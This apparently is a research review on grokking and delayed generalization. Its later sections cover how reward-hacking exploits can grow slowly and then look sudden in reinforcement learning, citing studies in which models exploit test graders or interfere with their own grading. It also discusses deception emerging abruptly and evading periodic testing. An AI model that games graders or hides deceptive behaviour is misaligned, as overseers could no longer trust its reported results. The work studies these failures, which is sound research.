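*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses measures developed for other purposes, so none of them depends on the solution to a particular task. The paper divides a network into the final layer, which produces the answers (the readout), and everything before it (the representation). Its main measure, the critical dimension, describes how well the representation separates examples with different answers. It is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions onto which the representation can be projected with at least an even chance that flat boundaries can separate the groups. A lower number means better separation.

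The experiments covered modular addition, the composition of shuffles and sparse parity, on transformers and on simpler networks. In every combination, the critical dimension fell before test accuracy began to rise. This early fall made up roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data. At the high end this is a clear early build-up, but a researcher watching the test data could easily miss an early fall of 5% of the total. The percentages can be calculated only after training ends, when the total fall is known.

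A second measure checks how closely the similarity between examples' representations matches the similarity between their answers. During the plateau, the match was much closer on training examples than on test examples, and the gap closed as the network generalized. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. The measure therefore distinguishes grokking from ordinary learning, but it probably can't distinguish a network that is about to generalize from one that never will, since both would show a closer match on training examples.

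Chou and colleagues also examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits. The original recipe multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training examples. During the plateau, the critical dimension rose and a new readout fitted to the representation became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. The network finished with a test accuracy of about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for a much simpler method. With standard training, the delay disappeared. As in ridge regression, the delay did not come from hidden progress toward a good solution. The critical dimension distinguished this case from the arithmetic tasks, where it fell.

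Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for cooperation between neurons. They used a quantity called O-information, which for n variables is

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + the sum over j of [H(variable j) − H(all except j)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Three copies of the same coin flip give Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. A positive value means that the variables mostly repeat one another. Now suppose there are two independent coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, but no single variable reveals anything about another. This gives Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, and the negative value indicates synergy, information that exists only in the combination.

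Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons to add modulo 97, and sorted the neurons into 10 groups to make synergy manageable to calculate. Synergy peaked early in the networks that later grokked, which had weight decay of 0.1 or 2. It was lower in networks with weight decay of 10 or 50, which never grokked.

This is one of the few direct comparisons with failed runs, but it is weak. Pearce and colleagues found that very strong weight decay can stop a network from learning even its training data, in which case training accuracy would already show the failure. A harder test would compare networks that all fit their training data, only some of which go on to generalize. With weak weight decay, synergy also fell after its first peak and rose again later, so the first peak gave little indication of when the network would generalize. Clauw and colleagues say they need more models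 and statistical tests to confirm that early peaks predict grokking.

### Predicting the date of the jump

Detecting a build-up is easier than predicting when it will show in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues could not predict the timing of the jump even with a full account of the circuit. A prediction requires knowing both how fast the measured curve will keep rising and what level it must reach. The rate can be hard to foresee. In sparse parity, for example, the weights grow at an accelerating rate, so a straight line drawn through the first half of training would put the jump far too late.

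Of the measures that don't require knowing the solution, the refit gives the longest warning, but it does little to distinguish runs that grok early from runs that grok late. In all 20 of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's runs, it first scored 90% at the same checkpoint, although the networks themselves grokked at times spread over about 2,000 updates. Someone who had already seen several runs could predict a jump roughly 3,100 to 5,200 updates after the refit succeeded. The same forecast would fail for their transformers, where the refit succeeded only after the jump. Sivasankar's synchronization measure had a similar weakness, since its timing was only weakly related to when the networks grokked.

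In sparse parity, at least, the time a network takes to succeed depends mostly on its starting weights, not on the random examples it sees in training. When Barak and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting weights with different random examples, the runs succeeded at similar times, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. But knowing this doesn't provide a shortcut for calculating the time, and the obvious way to find out is to train the network.

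A model that learns many things may generalize on each at a different time, so there may be no single transition to predict. When Mallinar and colleagues trained one Recursive Feature Machine on two arithmetic tasks at once, it grokked them at different points. They expect the same of the many skills involved in language, in which case predicting when a model will learn one skill would help little in predicting when it will learn another.

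## Does gradual progress refute the view that training leaped to a distant solution?

People who say that training "leaped" to a solution may be making any of four claims:

- The weights moved a long way in very few steps.
- The network wandered at random until it happened on a good solution.
- The final solution works very differently from the early one.
- The network's early behaviour gave no warning of the change.

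The evidence from the plateau counts heavily against random wandering but is compatible with the last two claims, both of which are largely true in modular addition. The claim about the weights is not very informative.

### Did the weights jump?

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, the optimizer rarely moves a weight by more than about 0.001 in one step, apart from the shrinkage due to weight decay. Any run with those settings therefore traces a nearly continuous path, even an imaginary run that makes no progress for 10,000 epochs and then switches solutions within 500. So we can't tell from continuity alone whether training progressed gradually or leaped to a distant solution.

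The nearest thing to a literal jump is a slingshot, a spike in the loss that moves the weights some distance. Other researchers had linked grokking to slingshots. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an Alignment Forum post that preceded the paper, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) traced the spikes in their networks to 32-bit rounding error, which turns very small losses into zeros. When they calculated the loss with 64-bit numbers, the spikes disappeared and the networks still grokked. These networks therefore didn't need slingshots to grok, though slingshots may help others.

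### Did the network wander until it got lucky?

Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* gives the fullest version of the random-walk explanation. In a network with barely enough weights to fit the training data, the weight settings that fit it perfectly form scattered islands, and training gets stuck on the first one it reaches. With more weights, the islands merge into one connected surface. Training reaches this surface at a more or less random point, which probably generalizes badly, then drifts across it at random until it eventually reaches a region that generalizes well.

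The drift comes from gradient noise. Many training procedures calculate each gradient from a small random sample of the training data, so each step is slightly off. Weight decay speeds up the search by confining it to small weights, where Millidge expects the good regions to be.

Nanda and colleagues' main run and Lin and Wang's three main tasks had no such noise, because every step used the whole training set. Once the starting weights and training data were set, no randomness remained to drive a random walk.

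A blind search should also produce widely scattered finishing times. The 20 main runs of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan all reached 90% held-out accuracy within a range of about 2,000 updates. Suppose instead that each run, from update 4,500 on, had the same small chance of finding the solution at every update. Even with the average wait that fits best, about 6,000 updates, each run would have only a 12% chance of finishing in that range, and the chance that all 20 would do so is less than one in 10^18.

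Millidge saw a different problem with the original argument, which didn't explain why a random walk should end in regions that generalize, or stay there. *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) offers two answers. First, noise keeps pushing the weights off the surface and the gradient keeps pulling them back. Where the loss rises steeply on either side, each cycle moves the weights further along the surface than in a flat region. The weights therefore leave steep regions quickly and stay longer in flat ones, which tend to generalize better. Second, flat regions take up far more room in a large network, so even an unbiased walk would spend most of its time in them.

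The first answer gives the walk a direction, which means much of the criticism of the original version was right. The second keeps the search undirected. Both require gradient noise, so neither explains the main run, which had none.

By contrast, *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that weight decay moves the weights along the surface in the direction that reduces their overall size fastest while the training loss stays at zero. Its example is a model with three weights and one training example, in which the inputs are all 1 and the right answer is 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit this example. Suppose training first arrives at (4, 1, −2). The model then gives 4 for the input (1, 0, 0), but the correct answer, the sum of the inputs, is 1. Very weak weight decay halves each weight's distance from 1 at regular intervals, so the weights pass through (2.5, 1, −0.5) and (1.75, 1,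 0.25) on the way to (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. The model's answer for (1, 0, 0) therefore approaches 1 gradually, although it is correct only at the end.

This agrees with theories of slow drift, such as Boursier and colleagues'. For modular addition it can hold only approximately, because the usual classification loss never reaches exactly zero.

The evidence of direction in real networks comes mainly from excluded loss, which rose smoothly for about 8,000 epochs in the main run. Nanda and Lieberum concluded that the curve disproved the random-walk hypothesis. A second measure supports them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tracked how evenly the work was spread over the 256 neurons in a network's first hidden layer, using the participation ratio:

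PR = (sum of aⱼ)² / (n × sum of aⱼ²).

Here n is the number of neurons and aⱼ is the overall size of the weights leading out of neuron j. PR is 1 if all neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1/256 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. In five runs, PR was 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, PR had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and it changed by at most 0.05 afterwards. Random wandering would be unlikely to bring all five networks to such similar values.

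### How different is the final solution from the early one?

In modular addition, the memorizing solution and the final solution have little in common. In the main run, the finished network depended on the key frequencies, which the memorizing solution did not use. Training discarded the memorizing solution thousands of epochs after it had reached perfect training accuracy.

Proponents of the gradual reading have to accept this, but they add that the network could get from one solution to the other without first getting worse at the training task. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a one-layer transformer that answered every training question correctly at every checkpoint they logged, while its held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and Lieberum said they were surprised that a network could move between the two circuits while keeping good performance.

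Their explanation is that memorizing can become more efficient in stages. A network that uses the fact that a + b equals b + a, for example, needs to store only half as many answers. This lowers the training loss and allows smaller weights, so the gradient and weight decay both push the network toward it. Using more regularities further reduces what the network must store, and the Fourier circuit uses all of them.

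A commenter on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* asked how a general circuit could start to form. The commenter argued that weight decay should remove a very weak one, because it adds to the weights but can't yet replace any of the memorization. Nanda replied that the network seems to weaken memorization as the general circuit forms, which he found very surprising and had not examined closely.

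The three-layer example used earlier to explain circuit efficiency shows that the worry is reasonable. If the Fourier circuit provides x of the total margin of 12 and memorization provides the rest, the sum of squared weights is proportional to

x^(2/3) + 4(12 − x)^(2/3).

This total is smallest when x = 12, but as x grows from zero, the total first rises and begins to fall only when x passes 12/65, or about 0.18. Weight decay works against the circuit until that point, after which every further transfer makes the weights smaller. These numbers come from a toy model with two separate circuits and a fixed total margin, but they suggest that the circuit needs a small head start, which could come from the random starting weights or from early in training, when the loss is still high.

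### Are the final frequencies already favoured at the start?

Nanda and Lieberum considered three ways in which a circuit with several interdependent parts might get started:

- **A lucky start.** The random starting weights contain rough versions of many circuits, and training strengthens the useful ones. Researchers call this the lottery ticket idea.
- **A random walk.** The weights drift until a half-formed circuit appears.
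- **Evolution.** One part is useful alone, and the others develop around it.

They had a counterexample to the evolutionary account as a complete explanation. They trained a network to spot repeated stretches in random sequences, and it learned to do so even though this seems to need two attention heads, neither of which helps without the other. They thought the lucky start explained most of what happens, mainly because a random walk seemed unlikely to find such a small target.

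Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested the lucky-start idea on modular addition. Their networks had an embedding of 128 numbers per symbol, followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The random initial embedding contains every frequency at roughly similar strength, but only three to five remain by the end of training.

Researchers fixed the embedding's starting values, then trained 50 times with different random weights elsewhere and different training sets. They repeated this for 10 embeddings. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. To check for a causal effect, they made one frequency stronger or weaker before training. A frequency much stronger than the others survived nearly every time, and one much weaker rarely did.

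A frequency's starting strength still doesn't determine whether it survives training. Strong frequencies sometimes disappeared, and the surviving frequencies varied between runs with the same embedding. In another test, the team made two frequencies strong and reduced all the others to almost nothing. The strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the nearly absent frequencies instead of keeping the second strongest.

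The team also trained a simple classifier to predict each frequency's survival from its strength and growth rate over the first four steps. It was right 83.8% of the time. But with p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, predicting that every frequency will die is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the test contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors, the classifier adds little to the evidence from the correlation and the interventions.

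He and colleagues proved a related result for individual neurons. If each neuron starts with one frequency and small weights, the other frequencies stay negligible throughout the initial stage of training. The result relies heavily on the single-frequency start, whereas ordinary random weights contain every frequency.

Nanda's favourite evidence for the lucky start was a video by Eric Michaud, which shows a network's untrained embedding along the two directions in which its trained embedding forms a circle. The numbers already lie in something like a circle before training. This is suggestive, but Ding and colleagues point out that when an embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, some choice of directions will give a perfect circle even if the embedding is random. Nanda also conceded that it is hard to distinguish a circuit present at the start from one found in the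 first 200 steps.

Whether the bias arises at step 0 or step 200 hardly matters for the view that training leaped to a distant solution, because the plateau in the main run began later, around epoch 1,400. The evidence suggests that some frequencies are already favored before the plateau starts, though the final choice is not yet settled.

### When does the outcome become fixed?

Lin and Wang looked for the point in the plateau at which a small disturbance can no longer change which solution a network reaches. They trained a network and saved its complete state every 25 epochs, from when it first fitted the training data until 1,000 epochs before it reached 95% test accuracy. From each saved state they started ten copies, and in each copy they raised or lowered the weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 for 500 epochs before restoring its usual value. They call this brief change a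 pulse. They then trained each copy further and recorded how much earlier or later it generalized than the original.

The pulses were gentle. The usual weight decay was between 1.5 and 5.0, depending on the task. At a learning rate of 0.001, the strongest upward pulse makes a weight with no gradient about 12% smaller than it would be without the pulse, and the weakest makes it about 2.5% smaller.

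| Task | Random starts screened | Runs analyzed | Saved states used | Copies trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-or-even (same parity) | 1,000, of which 105 qualified | 30 | 8,119 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | 508, of which 24 qualified | 24 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
| Addition modulo 67 | No screening | 16 | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | | 70 | 23,926 | 239,260 |

In one typical odd-or-even run, the model fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Weight-decay pulses before about epoch 5,000 had erratic effects, and a stronger pulse might speed up generalization, delay it or do less than a weaker one. The effects became consistent between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. From then on, extra weight decay sped up generalization, reduced weight decay delayed it, and stronger pulses had larger effects in both directions.

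To check this across runs, Lin and Wang measured how closely the delay followed a straight line as the pulse got stronger. They scaled the measure so that 0 is the average for randomly shuffled delays and 1 is a perfect line. The average over the 30 odd-or-even runs rose during the plateau and approached 1 near the end. The change was not a side effect of shrinking weights, because the small changes in the weights' overall size were almost uncorrelated with the changes in the ordering (median correlation −0.03).

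The second measurement concerns which solution each copy reached. Lin and Wang took the original network and a disturbed copy, each at the moment it first reached 95% test accuracy, and blended their weights:

blend(s) = (1 − s) × original weights + s × copy's weights.

They calculated the blend's test loss at 51 evenly spaced values of s from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the blend's loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the two networks' losses. If the barrier is near zero, every blend works about as well as the networks. If it is high, a region of poor performance separates them.

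A model with two weights, u and v, shows how the loss barrier between two solutions can be high or almost absent. Suppose its output is u × v, the right answer is 1, and the loss is (uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 0.5) all have zero loss. Halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), where the loss is 1, so there is a barrier between them. Halfway between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), the output is 1.125 and the loss is only 0.016, so there is almost no barrier. In a larger network, two solutions with a high barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path with low loss.

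On the odd-or-even task, early pulses often led to solutions separated from the original by a high barrier. The barriers fell rapidly around the time that the timing effects became ordered, and then approached zero. Later pulses still changed when the network generalized, but hardly changed which solution it reached. Lin and Wang call this canalization, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington. He pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. A push near the top can send the ball into another valley, but a push further down mostly changes how soon the ball arrives.

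Sparse parity showed the same late trend. In modular addition, however, the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became ordered. In the modular addition runs that used a penalty on absolute values instead of weight decay, the barriers in test loss were also near zero for most of the period Lin and Wang scanned. So in modular addition the network seems to settle early on a group of connected solutions, and the rest of the plateau mostly determines how long it takes to reach them. This fits the evidence that some frequencies have an advantage from the start.

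A late pulse leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone might shrink the barriers. Lin and Wang compared two sets of pulses that started only 500 epochs apart, one before the effects became ordered and one just as they did, and followed both for up to several thousand epochs. Only the earlier pulses sent the weights in clearly different directions. This makes the drift-time explanation less likely, but the comparison covered only three runs and two dimensions of the weights' movement.

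The selection of runs is a bigger limitation. On the odd-or-even task, Lin and Wang used only the first 30 runs that looked like textbook grokking. For sparse parity, they also excluded any run whose test accuracy dipped on the way up. The modular addition results don't have this problem, since they include all 16 random starts.

Some copies also never reached 95% within 40,000 epochs, so they have no barrier to measure. A few odd-or-even runs had many such copies. A small disturbance can evidently determine whether such a network generalizes within that limit, as well as how it generalizes.

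A network can also keep changing how it divides the solution among its neurons after it has generalized. *Grokking Can Be Steered* continued training a network that had already grokked, using a modified rule that gives every neuron in the first hidden layer a gradient of equal size. Over the next 30,000 epochs, the computation spread over more neurons while test accuracy stayed above 95%. Networks trained with the modified rule from the start used about 254 of the 256 neurons, compared with about 154 under the ordinary rule, but still added with the same Fourier method.

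### The best case for each reading

The case for a leap is strongest on the odd-or-even task. During the first half of the plateau, a small nudge could send training to a different solution, and most random starts never generalized. In the earlier comparison of progress measures, restricted loss gave almost no advance warning of generalization. Each training step followed from the one before, but the process was so sensitive to small changes that an observer would have struggled to tell it from a random one. Only the pulses showed that the network had come under steady pressure towards a solution.

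The evidence for gradual progress is strongest on modular addition. Every random start in Lin and Wang's experiment led to grokking, the barriers were low early, and the frequencies in the final solution had an advantage before training began. In the main run, the circuit's contribution to the training answers grew for thousands of epochs. Someone who holds the leap view can still argue that the last stretch was abrupt, even in measures with no threshold.

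Each reading therefore fits one of the two toy problems, and the disagreement is partly about which problem is typical. Results from these two problems can't show which is typical for larger models.

### What would phase changes mean for alignment?

The claim that early behaviour gives no warning matters most for safety. Unlike restricted and excluded loss, Lin and Wang's pulses need no knowledge of the solution, but they don't provide a forecast either, because measuring a pulse's effect means training copies of the network until they generalize. Each original run needed about 3,400 copies.

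In a 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum speculated about the implications for large language models. They thought grokking itself was probably not relevant, since these models rarely see the same text twice. They were more concerned with phase changes, periods of training when a network's loss on some task drops abruptly after little or no improvement. They found phase changes in all the small tasks they examined, even with plentiful data and no delay between training and test performance. In their view, a phase change appears as grokking when data are limited and weight decay only slightly favours the general solution.

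They suggested that the parts of a circuit reinforce one another. While all the parts are weak, improving one barely reduces the loss. As each part gets stronger, improving the others reduces the loss more, so the growth accelerates. A large model's smooth loss curve might then be the sum of many small phase changes. Their small-scale example was a network learning to add five-digit numbers. Its overall loss curve had several bumps, and when they separated the loss by digit, each of the six digits of the answer had its own phase change.

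If most circuits form this way, dangerous abilities such as deception might also appear abruptly. Developers could then get fewer warning shots, and testing a model regularly during training would be less reliable. Such testing might work if a model tries to deceive before it can do so well, but would fail if the model went quickly from not trying to being extremely good at it. However, Nanda and Lieberum also suggested that an ability like deception may depend on many circuits that form at different times, in which case it could develop gradually.

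They drew a second lesson from the similar training losses of the memorizing and general solutions. Researchers often predict what a network will learn by asking what would give a low loss, but that doesn't help when two very different mechanisms do equally well. A deceptive model would have a reason to give the same answers as an aligned one, so its loss would be the same. In modular addition, researchers could tell the two mechanisms apart only by looking inside the network or testing it on questions outside the training set.

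## How can a slowly growing exploit look sudden in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own attempts, whereas the network in the addition experiments trains on the right answer to every training question at every step. If an exploit appears in one attempt in a thousand, training can reward it only that often. The exploit therefore spreads slowly while it is rare and quickly once it is common, so continuous growth can look like a jump.

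### The growth equation

A toy model, not fitted to any real run, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each attempt is either the exploit, with probability p, or honest work, and the exploit earns D more reward on average. The model controls p through a single number, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so gradient ascent on the average reward gives

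dz/dt = ηD p(1 − p),

where η is the learning rate. The probability then grows at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × dz/dt = k p²(1 − p)², with k = ηD.

While p is small, this is close to dp/dt = kp², the same accelerating growth as in the idealized sparse parity network. So the average number of attempts per exploit, 1/p, falls at a nearly constant rate. Going from one exploit in 1,000 attempts to one in 500 takes about half as long as going from one in 1,000 to exploits in 90% of attempts.

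The time to get from p₀ to p is (F(p) − F(p₀))/k, where

F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)).

With time in units of 1/k, the hack rate takes 905 units to rise from 0.1% to 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and another 27 to reach 90%. It spends about 88% of that time below 1% and about 3% rising from 10% to 90%. If the whole rise took 1,000 training steps, the hack rate would pass 1% at about step 880 and 10% at about step 974. On a chart running from 0% to 100%, this looks like a flat line followed by a sudden jump.

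One of the two factors of p arises because the model generates its own data. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) identified this coupling of learning and data generation as a source of plateaus in reinforcement learning in *Ray Interference*. In their simplest task, the gradient is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the probability of the right action. With supervised learning, it is proportional to 1 − u, and the plateaus disappear. The same change removes one factor of p from the toy model, giving dp/dt = kp(1 − p)², and p then spends only 13% of the time below 1%.

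### What reward normalization changes

Many current methods rescale rewards. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, often 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

If the exploit is the only thing that earns a reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when the exploit is rare. Dividing by it strengthens the early signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, a study of training with unreliable graders, derived the equation for this case, in which the exponent falls from 2 to 3/2:

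dp/dt = k p^(3/2) (1 − p)^(3/2).

This equation assumes very large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the update for groups of any size. A group in which every attempt earns the same reward produces no update, and at p = 0.1% about 98% of groups of 16 contain no exploit. Their formula implies that when p is well below 1/G, where G is the group size, the average push on the log-odds is about p√(G − 1). This push is proportional to p, so the exponent goes back to 2.

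| Training rule | Time below 1% | Time from 1% to 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division by the standard deviation | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Division, groups of 16 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Division, very large groups | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Supervised learning from examples of the exploit | 13% | 14% | 73% |

The shares are for growth from 0.1% to 90%. In the runs with groups of 16, normalization speeds up growth but hardly changes how sudden it looks.

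Honest success also brings the exponent back to 2, because rewards then vary within a group even when nobody exploits anything. Suppose the exploit always earns full reward and an honest attempt earns it with probability h. From the equation of Rad and colleagues, a rare exploit then grows in very large groups at a rate proportional to

√((1 − h)/h) × p².

The first factor is 3 when the model solves 10% of its problems honestly, 1 when it solves half, and 1/3 when it solves 90%. An exploit should therefore spread about nine times as fast on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

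### When no attempt contains the exploit

If p = 0, the growth equation gives no growth. Rad and colleagues point out that in their model, training can strengthen only behavior that already occurs occasionally. In practice, the same limit applies if p is above zero but too small for the exploit to appear in any of the attempts made during training.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how long a model with one right and one wrong response to a prompt should take to start improving. Under GRPO, the probability of the right response does not change until a group contains both a success and a failure. If that probability starts at p₀ and the model makes b attempts per visit to the prompt, the average number of visits needed to improve is at least 1/(bp₀). For a one-in-a-million behaviour and groups of 16, that is at least 62,500 visits.

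This wait is a blind search, so no progress measure could predict when it will end. Barak and colleagues ruled out this kind of search as the explanation for how networks learn sparse parity.

Some exploits seem too rare for a model to find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two settings in which hacking never took off within the standard training time. One rewarded a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and the other rewarded rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. The paper suggests that the model used these styles too rarely to discover that they were rewarded, but does not test this with longer training.

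EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that it was harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning, on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. If so, a model that found an exploit on one problem would have to find it again on the next.

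Related behaviour can remove the barrier by raising the exploit's probability. The clearest evidence concerns skills rather than exploits, but training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a four-billion-weight model on programming puzzles that it had failed in all 128 tries per puzzle. When only complete solutions earned a reward, training stalled. The team then gave partial credit for each test passed before switching back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

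Sun and colleagues call this grokking, although the model had not fitted its training problems first, so its reward on those problems was flat too. They describe the jump as the discovery of a key strategy. The growth equation also predicts a long stretch below 1% followed by a steep rise if the strategy is already present but rare, and the success rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

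Easier problems can have the same effect as partial credit. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that adding easier samples to training let a model solve a hard task it had never solved. Changing the reward or encouraging more varied attempts did not work. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a theoretical reason. In a small transformer that learns to carry out sequences of steps, learning problems of one length makes slightly longer ones learnable, so a smooth range of lengths gives steady progress, while large gaps cause long plateaus and abrupt jumps. If exploits also range from mild to serious, mild ones might lead to serious ones in the same way, though these studies did not test that.

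Earlier training can also introduce an exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an eight-billion-weight model exploited tests in 3% of its answers to a separate set of coding problems after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on the study's own task, the rate rose to 17%. For a model specialized for coding, the rate rose from 4% before either kind of training to 41% after both.

### Does the starting rate determine the onset?

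*SimHack* (October 2026) tests this question on a large scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems, 33 combinations of settings and over 19.3 million attempts. The models had 0.6 or 4 billion weights, and the environments had one of two known weaknesses in how they graded answers. The study defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

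The hack rate before training did not determine how long a model took to reach a 50% hack rate. Models that started with a higher rate sometimes took much longer. The time also varied widely between runs of the same starting model when the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate changed. Even runs with identical settings took different amounts of time, because the attempts are random.

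The researchers built a simulator that represents each problem by the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly simulates attempts and updates these probabilities across problems, because a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, then predicted when hacking would begin in the larger model under eight different training configurations. The only data they used from the larger model was its behaviour before training.

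The median onset in the simulations was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with the target settings. The simulator also ranked the eight sets of settings well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. One set had an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because the study recorded runs that never reached the onset as reaching it at the last step, leaving no onset to predict. Without that set, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still lower than that of five real runs.

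The simulator is still weak on rare behaviour. The researchers estimated starting rates from 1,024 attempts per problem in the main environment. A problem with a true rate of 0.01% would show no hacks in about 90% of such samples. The simulator replaces a measured zero with a small positive number, so its starting rate for these problems is a guess.

The exploit took off earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. The researchers suggest that more attempts make a rare hack more likely to turn up and be reinforced. More attempts should also speed up the exploit's early growth after the model has found it. In the growth equation with normalized rewards, the average push toward a rare exploit is proportional to √(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts per problem, so going from 16 to 64 attempts should roughly double that growth.

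Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. The researchers suggest this may be because the hard problems then come late in training, when correct answers are scarce and offer little competition to hacks. They used the simulator to choose four orderings that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset.

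Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Jessica Li, May 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, and *SimHack* cites it as evidence that the starting rate is informative. Li trained a one-billion-weight model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. She used a separate run for each word. The prompt never mentioned the word, so any increase in its use came from the reward.

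The last two columns of the table compare Li's results with the growth equation's predictions for each exponent, with the speed set so that the prediction for "forgotten" is exact.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps to reach 50% | Predicted, exponent 2 | Predicted, exponent 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 |
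| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 421 | 87 |

An exponent of 2 predicts far too long a wait for rare words. An exponent of 3/2 fits much better, and it is the one to expect if training normalized the rewards and the hidden word was the main source of differences between stories. Neither fits "midnight" well, because the wait was shorter than both predict. Between "midnight" and "forgotten", the log-odds rose at about the same speed regardless of p, possibly because optimizers such as AdamW enlarge small gradients.

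The test is rough because the starting rates are uncertain. The three lowest percentages match counts of one, two and three stories out of 640. If that was the sample size, the true rate for "Tuesday" could easily be several times higher or lower.

Li concludes that rare hacks are "slow" and that no level of rarity is safe if the model sometimes produces the behaviour. That holds for the five words in the table, but a word that never appeared in a run could not have grown.

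The two studies are compatible because Li changed only the word in this experiment, while *SimHack* also changed the training settings. In the toy model, the time to reach a high hack rate is about 1/(kp₀) when the starting rate p₀ is small. p₀ predicts the onset if k stays the same, but a difference in k can cancel a difference in p₀.

Li's other experiments show how much k can vary. They kept the same hidden reward but changed the visible task, which was to write text that followed a list of rules. The hidden word reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to follow every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did. It took 47 or 51 steps when the visible task was trivially easy, and 58 or 77 steps, depending on the version, when the model could improve gradually. Tasks that are too easy or too hard leave little variation in the visible reward, so the hidden reward has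 more influence after normalization.

### Hacking that fades and comes back

A hack rate can also fall before it rises. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with three to four billion weights on medium and hard programming problems, in an environment where the models could interfere with their own grading. They found the same three phases with both models and all five random starts:

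1. For about the first 10 steps, many attempts tried to interfere with the grading, but most failed and earned little.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
3. After about step 25, interference returned in a different form that worked, and it came to dominate.

By the end of training, the hack rate on test problems was 99.9% for one model and 78.9% for the other.

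The growth equation applies to behaviour that earns reward. The early form of interference mostly did not, so training discouraged it. The later form earned reward but was rarer at first, so it took time to spread. A developer who tracked all attempts to interfere would have seen them fall and might have concluded that training was fixing the problem. Reward and the share of successful hacks were better measures to track.

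Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of honest reward, and tested this in two ways. They first gave the models easier problems. One model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer, still did. They then limited how many correct attempts could count toward each update, from 50 down to 10. Stricter limits brought hacking back sooner in both models.

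The second test is strong evidence because it changed the supply of honest reward while keeping the problems and the exploit the same. Its result also agrees with the formula above, in which exploits grow faster when honest success is rarer. Wu and Tang suggest, but did not separately test, that the honest phase improved the models' later hacks by teaching them what a passing answer looks like. They deliberately gave the models access that models would not normally have in real training, and they say the results may not extend to larger models or other kinds of interference.

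### Jumps between models of different sizes

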